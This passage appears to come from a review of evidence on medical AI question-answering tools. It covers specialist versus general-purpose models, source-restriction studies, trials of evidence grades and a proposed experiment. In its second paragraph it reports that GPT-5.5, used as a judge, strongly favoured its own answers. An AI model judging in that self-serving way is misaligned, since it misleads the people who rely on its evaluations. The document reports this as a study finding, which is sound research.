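Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports on another 2026 study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone in New York. Three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on two standard benchmarks and on 100 real clinical questions, which 12 physicians helped to grade. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and objecting that general-purpose models may have seen the benchmarks'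 answers in training. UpToDate criticized the small sample, which others could not reproduce. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as required.

According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real questions from an institutional version of ChatGPT. So in both studies, the winner was the kind of product that had supplied the questions. The source of the questions can't fully explain the opposite results, because both teams also used HealthBench and still got opposite results there. But they graded the answers differently. A panel of three AI models scored the benchmark answers in the NYU study, while Feng's physicians chose between pairs of answers. When Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the same pairs, the models generally ranked the same system first as the physicians did, but ordered the rest differently. GPT-5.5 also strongly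 favored its own answers.

The difference may also depend on the task. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found that the two medical products were not significantly better than ChatGPT at suggesting diagnoses. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for difficult cases.

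### Fifty questions and five systems

The specialised tools had a much bigger lead in an older comparison. Low, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Answering real-world clinical questions*, put 50 questions to OpenEvidence, ChatRWD, ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. ChatRWD answers a question by running a new observational study, here on the health records of 63 million US patients, rather than by searching the literature. Nine physicians judged whether each answer was relevant, well supported by evidence, and good enough to justify or change their practice.

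By majority vote, the general-purpose models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2% to 10% of the questions, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence and 58% for ChatRWD. Where published research existed, 48% of OpenEvidence's answers were good enough to act on, compared with 37% of ChatRWD's. Where there was none, the figures were less than 10% for OpenEvidence and 52% for ChatRWD.

Atropos Health makes ChatRWD and employs many of the people who wrote the preprint *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024). According to the preprint, the team chose only questions that ChatRWD could potentially answer. The nine raters did not work for the company, but they knew which system had written each answer.

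The general-purpose models scored low mostly because of their references. They answered without a search tool, and between a quarter and almost half of the papers they cited could not be found. Most of the physicians rated 77% of Claude's answers as fully relevant, compared with 28% of OpenEvidence's, but few of Claude's answers were supported by real studies. Current models can look papers up, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would do.

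The physicians judged more of ChatRWD's answers good enough to act on than any other system's, even though the raters found that it had set up the study wrongly in 45% of its answers, in one case by counting antibiotics among migraine drugs. Under GRADE, a single observational study would also usually start at low certainty. This is a reason for caution about ratings of this kind. One physician did tend to prefer OpenEvidence because the studies it cited generally had stronger designs, and this is about the most direct evidence the comparison offers on the value of sorting.

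### Why comparing products doesn't test sorting

Besides ranking studies differently, OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 use different models and different collections of papers, run different searches, and write at different lengths and in different styles. Some of OpenEvidence's lead might come from its license for *JAMA* content, or from years of adjusting its answers to what doctors like to read. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization" in general, but it's impossible to tell from their data how much of the lead, if any, came from preferring better studies.

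The raters also didn't see OpenEvidence's letter grades, because the researchers collected its answers from the version available on 15 June 2026, almost four weeks before the company launched EvidenceGrade.

Many of the questions would not have tested whether sorting the evidence helps. One of the examples that Feng and colleagues published asks what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a lung mass, which any decent textbook covers. Another asks whether statins affect cognitive decline in older adults, and the answer depends heavily on which studies the system relies on. An average over both kinds of question doesn't show how well the system answers the second kind.

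The most serious problem is that readers can't see what an answer leaves out. Half of the ratings took about two minutes or less, which is too short to search for a missing trial or check how investigators ran the ones cited. Raters could easily prefer a fluent summary of four flawed studies to a hesitant summary of the one sound trial.

### Tests that change only the sources

Two studies come closer by keeping the model the same and changing which sources it can use. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of the AI search engine Perplexity on 130 neurology questions. Each version first searched the whole web, then only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which search had produced them.

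| System | Correct with the whole web | Correct with the two websites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which uses its own collection, got 82% right. A simple restriction on sources therefore made a consumer product at least as accurate as a specialised one.

These gains probably overstate what sorting can do, because the researchers had written the questions from the Academy's guidelines. Restricting the search therefore directed the models to the source of the answers. It also removed blogs and news sites, which is much easier than telling a sound trial from a flawed one. The stronger models also gained less. Citing a nonprofessional source halved the odds of a better rating for the basic version, but made no significant difference for the version that reasons step by step.

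*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without passages from the German guideline on the disease. With the guideline, the share of answers containing invented or false content fell from 42% to 4%, as judged by another language model. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, but the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, improved little or not significantly. Because the study compared a guideline with no sources at all, it supports giving a model good sources but doesn't show that a model needs help sorting good sources from bad ones.

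It also raises a doubt about blinding. The researchers had removed every citation from the answers, but 98.5% of the time the expert raters could still tell which ones had used the guideline. If raters can recognize a type of answer that easily, hiding the product's name may not stop them from favoring it.

Neither study gave a model the same papers with and without grades. The closest comparison is the test of META-RAG without its reliability scores, but the choice of papers also changed in that test.

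### Whether showing certainty changes decisions

A displayed grade can help only if clinicians understand and act on it. Most of the evidence on this comes from trials of guidelines and written summaries, and some of those trials are more than ten years old.

The trial closest to real practice took place on a hospital ward in Buenos Aires in 2012 and 2013 (Izcovich, Criniti and colleagues, 2015, *Impact of a GRADE-based medical question answering system on physician behaviour*). A doctor trained in evidence-based medicine collected questions from morning meetings. He spent up to two hours searching for evidence on each question, then wrote a short summary with a GRADE rating and a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose half of the 124 summaries to send to the doctors treating the patients and filed the rest.

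Doctors' decisions matched the recommendation for 79% of the questions when they received the summary and 44% when they did not. The summaries changed about one decision in three. The patients did no better, but the trial was far too small to detect a difference in survival, with 60 patients in each group and nine deaths in hospital.

The trial supports giving doctors an appraised answer, but it can't show what the GRADE rating added, because the control group received nothing. The results suggest the rating may not have mattered much, since doctors who received a summary were 1.9 times as likely as those who didn't to follow a strong recommendation, and 1.7 times as likely to follow a weak one. A weak recommendation is supposed to leave room for the patient's preferences, so following it more often isn't clearly an improvement. In a later study of 200 recommendations produced by similar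 quick methods, Izcovich and his team classified 6.5% as potentially misleading, and doctors would presumably have followed some of those too.

Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018), in *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, tested understanding more directly. They gave 496 clinicians in ten countries summaries of evidence with low or very low certainty, some with a recommendation and some without. Fewer than half correctly interpreted the summaries, including the size of the effect and the certainty rating. Adding a recommendation did not improve their understanding, but a strong recommendation did bring their intended decisions closer to the guideline panel's. More than 80% wanted a recommendation as well as the evidence.

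This casts doubt on whether a label such as "low certainty" will be enough, especially since most of these clinicians worked with evidence summaries at least monthly and were reading in a meeting rather than between patients.

In a randomized experiment in Mexico, 216 pediatricians and trainees read the case of a child with diarrhea and rated how inclined they were to use a drug called racecadotril. They then read a recommendation based on the same evidence, presented in one of four grading systems. On a 10 cm scale, their opinions moved by an average of 2.2 cm with GRADE and by 0.3 cm or less with each of the other three. So the format of a grade can change what doctors intend to do. However, every group saw some kind of grade, and a larger change in opinion isn't necessarily an improvement.

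Doctors also interpret the same wording differently. *Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries. After a strong recommendation, 87% would treat every eligible patient. After a weak one, 9% would treat everyone, 47% would treat selected patients and 44% would only consider treatment. This variation came from differences between the doctors, who had all read the same sentence, rather than between patients.

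The survey also tested how well ordinary phrases convey uncertainty. Only 48.5% of respondents took "is associated with improved life expectancy" to be a weaker statement than "causes improved life expectancy", while 87.3% recognized "could improve" as weaker. A developer could therefore convey uncertainty more clearly by changing a verb, without displaying a grade.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared clinicians' decisions with and without grades while keeping the model and the papers the same. Such an experiment would need four groups, with grades given to the model, the clinician, both or neither, because grades could help the model write a better answer or help the clinician judge it.

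| | Clinician sees no grade | Clinician sees the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Model gets the papers without grades** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Model gets the same papers with grades** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Groups 1 and 2 would read identical text, so any difference between them must come from the displayed grade or from chance. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show whether grades improve the answer itself. If group 3 did as well as group 4, a developer could use grades to produce the answer without showing them, which would keep the screen uncluttered.

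The clinicians would then decide what to do for a described patient, for example whether to prescribe the invented pneumonia drug. Before the experiment, a separate panel with the full trial reports would list the reasonable decisions, sometimes more than one. The people scoring the decisions would never see the answers, so it wouldn't matter that experts can recognize them.

The choice of questions would largely determine how big the experiment had to be. Suppose clinicians make a reasonable decision 60% of the time without grades, and *d* is the improvement that grades bring. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, the number of decisions needed in each of two groups is roughly

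7.85 × [0.6 × 0.4 + (0.6 + *d*)(0.4 − *d*)] / *d*²

If grades improve decisions by 10 percentage points, this comes to about 350 per group. But suppose they help only when sound and flawed studies point to different answers, and that this is true of one question in ten. With an ordinary mixture of questions, the average improvement would be 1 point, and each group would need about 37,500 decisions. This is another reason to choose questions on which sound and flawed studies conflict, and to report separately how common such questions are in practice. (Several decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike, which would push both numbers up.)

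The first test should use grades from trained reviewers. If those grades didn't help, better software for producing grades would be unlikely to help either. If they did, a second test could replace them with a program's grades and measure how much of the benefit remained.

### How rare such trials are

Research of this kind is unusual throughout the field. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) used a program to sort 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) met their standard for "trial-grade" evidence. Even that count is generous, because 208 of the 296 were observational studies and only 84 were randomized trials. Nine of the 835 publications on medical question answering were trial-grade.

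Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of health-care AI systems that retrieve sources (*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*). Researchers tested the system only offline, outside clinical work, in 89% of the studies. Only 30% evaluated the retrieval step separately, so most could not have shown whether a better answer came from better sources.

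Existing randomized trials tend to study old models. Half of those that named a model used one released at least 21 months before publication, and 62% used a family that its developer had stopped updating. Theslow pace of trials is not the main reason, because among studies of model families still in development, randomized trials used models about as recent as other studies did, though this comparison is based on only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers plan for the newest model available when they register a trial, or design the trial so that they can replace the model partway through.

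The second option suits an experiment on grades particularly well, because the papers, the grades and the patients could stay the same when the model changed. In both the neurology and mouth cancer studies, stronger models gained less from better sources. A trial that ran through two generations of models could show whether the benefit of grades shrinks in the same way, which those studies leave open.
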